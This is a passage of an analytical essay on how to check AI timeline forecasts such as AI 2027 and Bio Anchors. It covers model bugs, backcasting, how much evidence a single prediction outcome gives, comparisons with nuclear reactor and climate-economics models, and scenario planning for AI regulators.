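A common safeguard is to fit the model to half of the data and test it on the other half. But Oreskes and colleagues point out that builders nearly always adjust the model again after seeing the second half, so that half becomes part of the data used for fitting. The same problem arises when builders revise an AI forecasting model after each new AI system is released.

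Not all modellers accept such a strict view. Rykiel (1996) describes ecological modelling as split between people who think models can be validated and people who think they can only be invalidated. The better reason to distrust AI forecasts is that they have passed so few tests, since the logical argument applies to every claim about nature, including very reliable ones.

### Reading the code

The computational physicist who criticised the AI 2027 curve also compared the roughly 300-line program with its write-up. The forecasters' preferred model began with RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to AI systems' scores to estimate when the scores would reach 1.5, roughly the level of the best human.

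The simulation used each forecaster's own range for the date instead of that curve. The curve's 80% range ran from early 2026 to early 2027, Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026, and Lifland's from September 2025 to January 2031.

The forecasters replied in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* (2025) (titotal is the physicist's username). They had published their ranges, and the physicist withdrew an initial claim that these were missing from the write-up. The forecasters had also explained that they adjusted the curve because no record scores had appeared in early 2025. But they agreed that they hadn't been clear and that the RE-Bench step had little point. They had included it largely because they ran short of time, and they dropped it from their next model. Adjusting a curve by judgement is legitimate, but many readers would have thought the date came from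 the data when it was an author's guess.

The physicist also found that a widely shared chart of rising time horizons didn't come from the simulation. The forecasters had drawn it separately, with a different rate of acceleration, and later found a bug in the code that drew it. Kokotajlo had posted new METR results beside the curve and called them consistent with AI 2027's prediction, while warning that it was far too early to tell. That comparison couldn't test the model, because the model hadn't produced the curve. The forecasters apologised, but noted that the model's typical path was lower than the chart's curve in 2025, so using it would have made the new results look like stronger evidence for short timelines.

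### Trying extreme inputs

An implausible input can show whether the parts of a model are connected as described. If the RE-Bench curve levelled off at 1.4, AI would never score 1.5, so a simulation that used the curve would never get past its first step. Lifland and Jurkovic tried only ceilings from 1.75 to 2.25 and reported that the choice made little difference. A ceiling of 1.4 would have made no difference either, which would have revealed that the simulation did not use the curve.

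When a Reddit user started the simulation at 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the median date for the superhuman coder moved only to 2035. That seems absurd, because an AI at 15 nanoseconds can do almost nothing.

Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling time, because under the argument for acceleration, the speed of doubling depends on the AI's ability rather than the date. Going from 15 nanoseconds to 15 minutes takes about 36 doublings. If each takes 10% less time than the one before, and the doubling that starts at 15 minutes takes 4.5 months, then the first takes about 16 years and reaching 15 minutes takes about 160 years. This is a good defence of the curve, but the program still let users change one input without the other.

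### Running the model backwards

The forecasters assumed that AI was already speeding up research and would speed it up much more by the time the superhuman coder arrived. The physicist ran this part of the model back to 2022 and got a research pace of about 0.6 times that of 2024, implying a rise of about two-thirds in two years. By Jurkovic's own estimate, AI tools had made progress in algorithms only 3–30% faster.

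The forecasters traced most of the problem to a mistake in how the program filled in the values between today and the superhuman coder. Lifland's median speed-up was 1.1 times at the start and 8.5 times at the end. If x is the fraction of the distance covered, the program used:

speed-up = 1.1 × (8.5 ÷ 1.1)^x

Lifland had meant to apply the same kind of growth only to the part of the speed-up above 1:

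speed-up = 1 + 0.1 × (7.5 ÷ 0.1)^x

| Position | Program | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Halfway to the superhuman coder (x = 0.5) | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Starting point (x = 0) | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| The same distance into the past (x = −0.5) | 0.40 | 1.01 |

The 0.40 can't be right, because the baseline is research done without any AI, so research with no AI should match it, not be slower. The two formulas agree at the starting point, so checking only the present value wouldn't have revealed the mistake. The mistake also affected the forecast, because the program set AI's speedup of research too high on the way to the superhuman coder.

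Correcting this one mistake moved the median date nine months later. All the corrections and improvements suggested by the physicist and another critic, Peter Johnson, plus a few of the forecasters' own, together moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The forecasters paid each critic $500.

Two errors also cancelled out in the backcast of the time horizon. Before the program was corrected, the version with steady doublings matched METR's older results fairly well. Its doublings were too fast for the historical record, but the program's mistaken slowdown in past research offset this. After the correction, that version fitted the oldest results worse, while the accelerating version fitted much better. The forecasters said the better fit was partly luck, because they hadn't run a backcast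 before publishing.

Even a good backcast is limited evidence. No measurements of past research speeds existed, so the forecasters compared the corrected model with the combined guesses of six people, including Lifland and Kokotajlo. Builders also know roughly what happened and can choose a model that fits it.

### Comparing separate models

The physicist drew six curves through METR's record, each with a plausible explanation. Depending on the curve, superhuman coders would arrive within a year, in about ten years or never. The physicist endorsed none of the curves. The AI 2027 forecasters liked the exercise and said it would have suited their own blog.

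If several separately built models agreed, their agreement would be stronger evidence the fewer data sources and assumptions they shared. Suppose two models each give a date with a typical error of four years. If their errors are independent, the average of the two dates has a typical error of 2.8 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, perhaps because both models use METR's data and assume that current trends continue, the average still has a typical error of 3.8 years.

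### How much one outcome teaches

A prediction written down in advance is a stricter test than a backcast, because the builder can't adjust the model to fit the answer. But one prediction may teach very little. Suppose one model gives an event a 20% chance of happening by 2028 and another gives it 5%. The likelihood ratio, which compares how probable each model made the result, shows how far the result should shift our confidence:

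- if the event happens, 20% ÷ 5% = 4, so the evidence favours the first model by 4 to 1
- if it doesn't, 95% ÷ 80% = 1.19, so the evidence favours the second by about 1.2 to 1

Someone who began with equal confidence in the two models would give the first an 80% chance of being the better one if the event happened, and 46% if it didn't. About eight independent non-events of this kind would shift the odds as far toward the second model as one event would shift them toward the first. A year without the event is therefore weak evidence against a model that gave it only a 20% chance.

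Builders can learn more from questions on which the models disagree and neither answer would be a surprise. If one model gives 70% and the other 40%, a "yes" favours the first by 1.75 to 1 and a "no" favours the second by 2 to 1. Five independent answers of "yes" would favour the first by about 16 to 1. But real questions about AI are rarely that independent. One good year for AI could produce a "yes" to all five, which would make the evidence much weaker.

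Short-term questions also can't separate models that agree about next year but disagree about 2030. And the builder has to define the outcome precisely. If someone had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would have a 50% time horizon above 100 hours, METR's results would have proved them right or wrong depending on how they had decided to count cheating.

### Is a flawed model better than none?

The physicist concluded that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model with so little support, and should choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

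Lifland answered that people can't avoid making assumptions about timelines. Law school, for example, costs a lot at the start and pays off over decades. A student who ignores AGI because it is speculative in effect assumes it is far away, while one who avoids long commitments because the future is uncertain in effect assumes it may be close. Appealing to "extreme uncertainty" doesn't settle the matter, because the phrase can imply very different probabilities. If AGI is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 1,000 years, the chance within ten years is 1%. Giving some weight to the views of people who run AI companies makes that chance much higher and changes which plans are sensible.

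I think Lifland is right that the alternative to a written model is usually an unwritten one, and the interpolation mistake could be found only because the model was written down. But writing a model down helps only once somebody checks it. Before the mistake was found, anyone who relied on Lifland's August 2027 date was using a figure more than two years earlier than the corrected one. The forecasters have since added a notice that their forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

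### Nuclear reactors

Nuclear engineers also had to estimate the risk of disasters they had hardly any record of. Sixty people worked for three years on the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975). They used event trees, which branch forwards from an initial fault, and fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. By multiplying probabilities along the branches, they estimated a chance of about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year that the core would melt. They put the uncertainty in their probabilities at a factor of five either way.

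Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), who reviewed the study in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, couldn't say whether its probabilities were too high or too low, but were certain that the ranges around them were too narrow. One reason was that the study dealt poorly with single causes that disable several systems at once. Suppose two backup pumps each fail once in 100 times. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 times. If a fire also destroys both once in 1,000 times, the chance of losing both is about 11 times as high.

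Industry analysts disagreed with the panel about the study's probabilities but agreed that its ranges were too narrow. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argued that the study's average risk was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small.

Lewis and colleagues also complained that readers could hardly follow a calculation through the study. According to the NRC's summary of the review, the study's staff had sometimes ignored or evaded good objections. The AI 2027 forecasters did better on both points. They published a short program that one person could check in their spare time, and they answered the criticism in detail.

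The panel still thought the method was sound and wanted regulators to use it more, especially to decide which dangers deserved attention. In January 1979 the NRC also supported wider use, but said it no longer considered the study's figure for overall risk reliable (NRC 1979, quoted by the anti-nuclear group WISE).

Ten weeks later, part of the core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. By then, American reactors of the kind studied had run for roughly 450 reactor-years. At the study's central estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, the chance of at least one melt in that time was about 2%. At 1 in 4,000, the top of the study's range, it was 11%, and at 1 in 2,000 it was 20%. A melt was therefore about 9 times as likely at 1 in 2,000 as at the central estimate, which is evidence for the higher rate, though one accident can't show what the true rate was.

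The study was better at identifying what could go wrong. It found that small coolant leaks, human error and disturbances that force a shutdown contributed a lot to the risk, and Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's priorities didn't reflect this. All three later played a part at Three Mile Island. The panel also doubted the study's conclusion that earthquakes added almost nothing to the risk. In 2011 an earthquake and tsunami cut off power and cooling at Fukushima in Japan, and three reactor cores melted.

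An AI developer could likewise learn more from a model's ranking of dangers than from its total. But reactor engineers could count how often pumps and valves failed, and they knew what each part was for, advantages that AI developers lack. Touzet and colleagues point out that training produces an AI system's internal structure, so developers have no complete design from which to predict its behaviour. Reactors also stay in service for decades, which lets regulators collect operating experience and revise their estimates. The NRC updated the study for five plants in a 1989 draft, then had the new work peer reviewed. AI developers replace their systems within months, and the worst outcome in Carlsmith's chain might leave nobody able to revise the estimates.

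### The economics of climate change

Economists use integrated assessment models to link greenhouse gas emissions to warming and warming to economic damage. Governments have used the results to put a price on the harm from a tonne of carbon dioxide. In his 2013 paper *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?*, the economist Robert Pindyck answered the title's question with "very little".

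Pindyck argued that the modellers choose some of the most important inputs arbitrarily. One is the discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. A $100 loss a century from now counts as $37 today at a discount rate of 1% a year, but as 76 cents at 5%. He also objected that the equations for economic damage had no basis in theory or data, and that the models couldn't be used to learn anything about the most important factor, the chance of a catastrophe.

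The damage equations have the same problem as the curves through METR's data. One version of William Nordhaus's DICE model puts the loss at about 2% of world output for 3°C of warming and 8% for 6°C. Martin Weitzman added a term that raises the loss to about 3% at 3°C and 50% at 6°C. Nobody has seen a modern economy at either temperature, so we can't tell from experience which equation is better.

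Some economists suggested assigning probability distributions to the uncertain inputs and running a Monte Carlo simulation. Pindyck replied in 2017 that this doesn't help if nobody knows the right distributions or equations. He preferred to ask experts directly how likely a climate catastrophe is and how much damage it would do.

Defenders of the models, including Gilbert Metcalf and James Stock, answered that governments need some figure for climate damage when they assess regulations. Leaving the damage out treats it as zero, which is certainly wrong. John Weyant emphasised that the models can help compare policies even when their absolute numbers are doubtful. These replies are close to Lifland's defence of AI 2027, and they are better reasons for having a model than for trusting any particular number from it. Pindyck's alternative also depends on judgement, but there are fewer places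 in it where that judgement could go unnoticed.

The comparison makes AI models look too good in one way. The climate half of an integrated assessment model rests on well-tested physics and a long temperature record, but nothing equally well tested links computing power or benchmark scores to the automation of research. In another way, the comparison makes AI models look too bad. A forecast of an automated coder by 2030 will prove right or wrong within a few years, while economists may wait a century to learn what 6°C of warming costs, if they ever do. The date of the automated coder is also a matter of fact, but no observation can settle the discount rate, because it partly depends on how much we think we owe to future people.

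## How earlier models compare with what happened

The AGI dates these models forecast are still in the future, but we can already check some of the inputs. Bio Anchors is from 2020, so we can now compare Cotra's forecasts of spending, hardware prices and software with several years of data.

### What Bio Anchors got wrong

Scott Alexander's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) compares Cotra's and Davidson's inputs with later figures from Epoch AI. By his account, both forecasters came fairly close on how much companies would spend and how quickly computation would get cheaper, but they greatly underestimated software progress. They expected algorithms to become about 30% more efficient each year, but efficiency roughly tripled each year.

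Davidson's original settings had effective compute growing about 2.5-fold a year. A forecaster who updated the model in 2025 estimated the actual growth at about 12-fold a year, with computing power growing roughly fourfold and efficiency threefold. The gap of 12 orders of magnitude in the earlier example takes 30 years to close at 2.5-fold growth a year, but 12 ÷ log10(12) = 11 years at 12-fold growth. That moves the date from 2050 to 2031.

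Alexander puts observed growth at 10.7 times a year, which is close to 12. His figure for the old forecast, 3.6, is more doubtful for two reasons. He gives the same number for the observed growth in computing power alone, though that could be a coincidence. Steady growth at that rate would also close the gap by about 2042, roughly ten years before Cotra's median. The figure may be a mistake, or it may describe only the early years of the forecast, before Cotra expected spending to slow.

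The share of the error due to software depends on the baseline. In orders of magnitude, software accounts for about three-quarters of the difference between 3.6 and 10.7, but only about half of the difference between 2.5 and 12. With the lower baseline, computing power grew about twice as fast as Davidson's settings implied, so the hardware forecasts look less accurate than Alexander suggests.

Cotra based her software estimate mainly on a 2020 study of image recognition. It found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68% a year. She chose a slower rate because researchers could optimise directly for that narrow test, but could not yet do so for transformative AI. Her adjustment accounts for about 30% of the shortfall in software, and the rest arose because the study's own rate was also too low. Alexander argues that this was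 because researchers had already found most of the easy improvements for that task, while the most advanced AI still had much more room for improvement.

Cotra had warned readers that she had spent less time on software progress than on any other main part of the model. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research later objected that the model was overconfident because it treated such inputs as single fixed values. Bio Anchors gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts. A wide range for software progress would have raised that chance and shown readers how much the forecast depended on this input. By 2022 Cotra had moved her own median to 2040.

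### Why a corrected model isn't a confirmed one

Alexander reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 once it uses Epoch AI's numbers, and that this matches current opinion. But the 2025 update also lowered the training requirement, which nobody had measured, from 10^36 to 2 × 10^32 FLOP. The new growth rates alone moved full automation from 2040 to late 2034, and adding the lower requirement moved it to late 2028. The headline figure of about 2030 is an average over scenarios that range from 2026 to 2035 and include further adjustments made by hand.

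The lower requirement comes from an estimate that AI in late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. The forecaster thought anything from 1% to 10% was plausible and admitted the number was hard to base on data. So only about half of the move from 2040 to 2028 came from measured trends.

Replacing a wrong growth rate with the observed one would make almost any model with a growth rate fit the past. It doesn't test whether AGI needs as much computation as the model assumes. Agreement with current opinion is also weak evidence, because the people who hold that opinion have seen the same trends.

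Even the arrival of AGI would now be weak evidence of how much computation it requires. At a growth rate of 12 times a year, each order of magnitude takes only 11 months, so requirements from 10^34 to 10^38 FLOP all give dates between 2029 and 2033. Predictions about the years before AGI are a better test. The central scenario of the 2025 update had the revenue of leading AI companies rising 3- to 10-fold that year, and it rose about 4.8-fold. The prediction was correct, but its range was wide, and it was about revenue rather than the computation AGI needs.

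Alexander still thinks Bio Anchors did most things well. He says the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that using only the most plausible one, a brain-sized model that learns from tasks lasting hours to days, hardly changes the result. One critic replied that cancelling out is no defence, because averaging helps when several estimates measure the same thing noisily, or when each describes a real possibility, but not when the estimates have nothing to do with the answer. The critic's example was the evolution anchor, in which more than 90% of the computation comes from tiny worms called nematodes.

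The critic also defended Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had argued in 2021 that some new method would make Cotra's calculation irrelevant. Since 2024, companies have improved AI by letting it compute for longer before it answers, which the critic counts as such a method. GPT-5 probably used less than about ten times GPT-4's training compute, whereas each earlier generation used about a hundred times as much as the one before. Alexander considers the change too small to count. A reader who took his side argued that long computation soon costs more than hiring a person, so training still matters most.

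The critic is right about the anchors, because a sensible average doesn't show that the estimates behind it were sensible. But Yudkowsky doubted that growth in effective compute would be a useful guide to progress, and so far it has been. His prediction that AGI would come before Cotra's date looks better than hers, though perhaps not for the reason he gave.

Forecasts based on the brain's computing power go back decades. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then changed the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this record is surprisingly good, but Moravec's first prediction was wrong and the other dates haven't arrived yet.

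### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* describes events month by month, so critics have more to check. Lifland says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that its overall timeline was similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. Comparing the scenario with what happened therefore also partly tests what Kokotajlo believed at the time.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates how fast each quantity was moving compared with the AI 2027 scenario. A pace of 100% means events are on schedule, and 50% means they take twice as long. The table shows some of the results.

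| Quantity | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, compared with a typical path in the timelines model | 100% pace | 104% pace |
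| 80% time horizon, compared with the chart the forecasters had shared | 100% pace | 66% pace |

The last two rows use the same measurements and differ only because the faulty chart rose faster than the model did.

The overall grade depends on the averaging method. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so the forecasters averaged within each category first and then across categories. This gave 58–66%, which they summarised as roughly 65%. Counting every prediction equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Averaging by category is sensible because the forecasters are less uncertain about how much computing power companies will have than about what AI will be able to do with it.

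The forecasters turn the pace into a date by lengthening the scenario's timeline to match. In *AI 2027*, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027, which begins 21 months after publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 months become 32, so this period would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 84%, it would end about a year earlier. After allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff, the forecasters expected the period to run from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

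Stretching the whole story assumes that its later parts will be late by the same proportion as its early ones. In the story, AI that speeds up AI research drives the events of 2027, and the predictions for 2025 hardly tested that. The closest test was the prediction about research uplift, which was behind schedule. But METR's trial with open-source developers had led the forecasters to lower their estimate of uplift at the start of the story. By late 2025, they thought uplift was at about the level they had originally estimated for early 2025. The AI Futures Project said in a reply that this arguably makes the grade unfairly harsh.

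Most of the story's descriptions of 2025, such as unreliable but increasingly useful AI agents, were on schedule. Some were safe predictions, and the forecasters admit that one passage about training was already true when they published it. They overestimated how far ahead the leading company would be. The story gives it a lead of three to nine months, and they later estimated the real lead at zero to two months.

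In August 2026 they raised the grade to 70–90%. They had also changed the list of predictions, so the higher grade doesn't by itself show that AI had caught up with the story. They dropped old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark ones, which removed the poor result on SWE-bench. Their biggest error on the new list was about how much public attention AI would get. They also found no sign that China had brought its AI projects together under the state, which happens in mid-2026 in the story.

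### Forecasts for 2025, question by question

The AI Futures forecasters chose their own predictions and graded them themselves. A survey by the website AI Digest is a useful comparison, because 421 people answered the same questions about the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the AI Futures Project and AI Digest. The last column of the table shows the actual change divided by the change the median forecaster expected.

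| Question | Start | Median forecast | Result | Actual ÷ expected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, research engineering | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| SWE-bench Verified, software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.56 |
| Cybench, hacking puzzles | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.74 |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.35 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.04 |
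| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 2.27 |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 0.11 |

The actual gain on the five benchmarks averaged 1.15 times the expected gain. That is a good result for a year in which most scores rose a lot, but the measurements have problems. The RE-Bench result covers only five of the seven tasks, and a commenter under *Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* thinks OSWorld probably has serious grading problems.

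Some forecasters had expected companies to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a system that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. The error on revenue was larger, and most of it came from underestimating growth. The survey's starting figure was also out of date, since the companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024, but even tripling that figure gives only $19.2 billion.

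The survey also asked how likely OpenAI was to raise its official risk level for its models in certain areas. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons, and OpenAI raised all three. Such forecasts are commonly scored by the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The median forecasts score 0.26, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. Three questions are far too few to judge anyone's skill, but the low forecast for weapons fits a wider pattern. Epoch AI mentions a study in which biology experts and people with strong forecasting records also greatly underestimated how much AI would help in biology.

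Forecasters who expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030 were about as accurate in their one-year predictions as those who expected it later. These results therefore give little reason to prefer either group's long-range dates.

Doing well one year doesn't guarantee doing well the next, either. Cotra came third in the survey, but she soon thought her January 2026 forecast for the time horizon was too cautious. In *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), she checks ten other predictions for the year. One was that AI wouldn't get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had decided that this was clearly wrong, but then found that the case was more ambiguous.

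### How the dates keep moving

In December 2025 the AI Futures forecasters replaced the AI 2027 timelines model. With Lifland's median inputs and time horizon growth that speeds up, the old model gave January 2027 for the superhuman coder and the new one gave December 2031. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* divides the five-year difference roughly as follows.

| Change | Effect on the date |
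|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can do all the coding | 2 years later |
| New input values, mostly for the time horizon | 1 year later |
| Slower projected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year later |
| Computing power for experiments added to the model | 1 year later |

The first row combines two corrections, one for ideas getting harder to find and one for too much uplift from early AI. The interpolation bug caused about half of that excess uplift.

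Only about 0.6 years of the five-year change between the old and new models' forecasts came from seeing 80% time horizons grow more slowly than expected. The size of the change shows that the old model's range made little allowance for mistakes in the model's structure. Under the new model, the chance that the superhuman coder would arrive before the old model's median date was only 9%.

By April 2026 the dates had moved back towards the present. The AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had shortened their estimate of how long the time horizon takes to double, from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.

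Kokotajlo had also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Cutting the target to a third removes 1.6 doublings, which at four months each is about six months, or roughly a third of the change in his date. He may have been right to lower it, but this part of the change came from revising what an automated coder would need, not from measuring how fast AI was improving.

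Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, published in August, moved the dates only slightly earlier. The two methods they had added to the time horizon use company revenue and coding uplift. The simplest uplift version assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median values were a current uplift of 2, a target of 20 and a doubling time of 5 months:

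months to wait = 5 × log2((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) = 21

That gives May 2028. If current uplift were 4, the average Anthropic's staff had reported in April, the wait would be 13 months. If it were 1.04, roughly the lowest value Kokotajlo considered plausible, the wait would be 44 months.

The revenue, uplift and time horizon methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason for a little more confidence. But in each method a forecaster must choose the level that corresponds to an automated coder, and the same person chose all three levels. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs, but Lifland saw the simple uplift model's results before setting his.

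The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. Some forecasters had already assumed this and others had not thought much about it, so their earlier dates aren't strictly comparable.

### The November 2026 revision

In November all the forecasts moved much earlier. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. Lifland's median had been about 2030. As recently as April, Kokotajlo had expected even the automated coder, which comes earlier in their model, only in mid-2028.

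METR's report on Anthropic was the biggest reason. METR estimated that the pace had doubled, with AI responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a 1.7-fold speed-up caused by AI (2^0.8 is about 1.7), which put the world five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure.

Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of the model, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November below 4%. If another model had put it at 40%, METR's estimate would favour that model by at least 10 to 1.

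Lifland and colleagues kept their model but used only the simulations that matched the 1.7-fold speed-up, which gave a median of February 2027 for the superhuman AI researcher. Also requiring a match with a 1.2-fold speed-up in May made the date later. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

Filtering works well if the simulations included the right answer but the model gave it too little weight. If the model's equations are wrong, the few simulations that match may do so for the wrong reasons. Lifland and colleagues considered several explanations for the model's error but couldn't reach strong conclusions, so the February date deserves less trust than naming a specific month suggests.

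The evidence that changed their minds is uncertain too. If the overall acceleration were 1.3 times, the low end of METR's range, AI's share would be only about 1.2 times. That is within the range of 1.15 to 1.3 that the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected for the year, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), but outsiders can't check the redacted evidence. Cotra, who works at METR and found the results alarming, agreed that the debate urgently needs more and better evidence.

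In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz says the forecasters were right to move their dates earlier, but he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He also asks why one report changed so many minds when Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing faster progress for months. Part of the answer may be that companies have reasons to exaggerate, so people trust an outside estimate more, even when it agrees with theirs.

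In the same month, Naam drew nearly the opposite conclusion from the slow growth of the 80% time horizon on OpenAI's real research tasks. He used hardly any data from Anthropic because the company hasn't released figures as detailed as OpenAI's. METR's estimate, by contrast, is about Anthropic alone. Both findings could be correct if the companies are progressing at different speeds, or if AI can speed up a company's research a lot while still failing too often to do long tasks unsupervised.

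## Writing scenarios and running exercises

A government that is hiring inspectors or drafting a law can't change its plans as quickly as forecasters changed their dates in November 2026. Scenario planners therefore start from a decision rather than a forecast, and look for a plan that would work in several very different futures. Herman Kahn pioneered the method at RAND in the 1960s. The oil company Shell made it famous by coping better than its rivals with the 1973 oil crisis, according to *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024).

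### Four futures for a regulator

Planners vary the details, but the usual steps are:

1. State the decision and when someone has to make it.
2. List the driving forces that could change how it turns out, such as technology, politics and the economy.
3. Pick the forces that are both important and uncertain. Important forces that are nearly certain go into every scenario.
4. Combine the uncertain ones into a few contrasting futures.
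5. Test each plan in every future.
6. Choose signs that would show early which future is arriving.

Suppose an AI regulator has to choose how to oversee powerful models. It decides that two uncertainties matter most: whether AI progresses slowly or fast, and whether a few companies control the most capable systems or many groups have them. The table gives made-up scores out of 10 for three plans in each of the four resulting futures.

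| Plan | Slow, concentrated | Slow, widespread | Fast, concentrated | Fast, widespread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve each powerful model before release | 9 | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| Write rules only after harm appears | 6 | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Hire testers, require incident reports, strengthen defences at hospitals and power companies | 6 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

Approval works well with a handful of developers, but not when thousands of people can modify a model they have downloaded. Waiting works well if AI develops slowly and is built by many developers, because early rules would burden many small developers for little benefit. It fails when AI changes faster than lawmakers can act. The third plan is the best in only one of the four futures, but it works acceptably in all of them, because better defences help a hospital regardless of who built the AI, and testers can examine a downloaded model as well as a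 company's own.

The regulator can also compare each score with the best score in the same column. The third plan falls short by at most 3 points, approval by at most 5 and waiting by at most 6. A regulator who wants to keep the largest shortfall, or regret, as small as possible would choose the third plan and wouldn't need to estimate probabilities.

Probabilities can still change the choice. If slow and fast progress are equally likely, approval scores 8 on average in a concentrated future and 2 in a widespread one, while the third plan averages 5.5 in both. Approval therefore has the higher expected score only if the chance of concentration is above about 58%, and the regulator can ask forecasters whether it is that high.

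One useful sign would be how long a freely downloadable model takes to match the best private one. If that lag grew from six months to two years, the regulator could add an approval scheme for the leading companies. A rise in how much AI speeds up research inside those companies could be a sign of fast progress, if the regulator can get the data.

The choice of forces also limits what the regulator can learn. Neither force in this example covers a war or a financial crash, so the third plan could still fail badly in one. But adding forces quickly makes the grid unmanageable. Convergence Analysis describes a study of European competition law by Hua and Belfield, whose parameters could combine into 486 futures. They mostly examined one parameter at a time, which can miss important combinations. For example, early AGI might be welcome if making AI safe is easy but disastrous if it's hard. Kilian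 and colleagues had 14 parameters and more than 15 million combinations. They used expert forecasts to reduce these to four scenarios, so their results depend on forecasts, which scenario planning is supposed to avoid.

### Testing a plan on thousands of futures

Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and others at RAND described in 2003, uses a computer to examine far more futures than a person could. They designed it for deep uncertainty, when experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities. The analyst runs a model of a plan over thousands of combinations of inputs, finds the ones in which the plan fails, and looks for a simple description of what they have in common. The analyst then changes the plan and repeats the process.

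For example, suppose the regulator plans to approve every powerful model and has enough staff to review 40 a year. The plan fails if:

number of developers × releases per developer each year > 40

The regulator thinks there could be anywhere from 2 to 20 developers, each releasing 1 to 6 models a year on average. If the computer samples these ranges evenly, the plan fails in about 40% of the combinations. It always fails when at least 10 developers average more than 4 releases each, and this simple rule covers 58% of all failures. The regulator might respond by reviewing only major releases. If those are half of the total, the plan fails in only about 9% of the combinations, but the regulator may miss a dangerous minor update.

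The computation is much like a Monte Carlo simulation, but the 40% is a share of the combinations tested, not a probability, because nobody has claimed that the combinations are equally likely. The regulator learns which conditions make the plan fail, and can then ask whether those conditions are likely enough to worry about. But the formula leaves out the quality of the reviews, so it can't reveal cases where reviewers miss a danger in a model they had time to examine.

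AI researchers have only begun to use this approach. In *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) applied the approach's principles by hand, without a simulation. They collected 28 scenarios about AI-enabled biological attacks, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI and concentration of power. To get a varied set, they chose three yes-or-no features for each type of threat, such as whether someone intends the harm, and looked for scenarios covering every combination. They then rated how useful 13 government capabilities would be in each scenario.

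The abilities to mobilise institutions and to act jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most of the decision rules the team tried. If that result holds up, a government could start on both before deciding how cautious it wants to be. The order was different under one rule, which counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use qualified in 32%.

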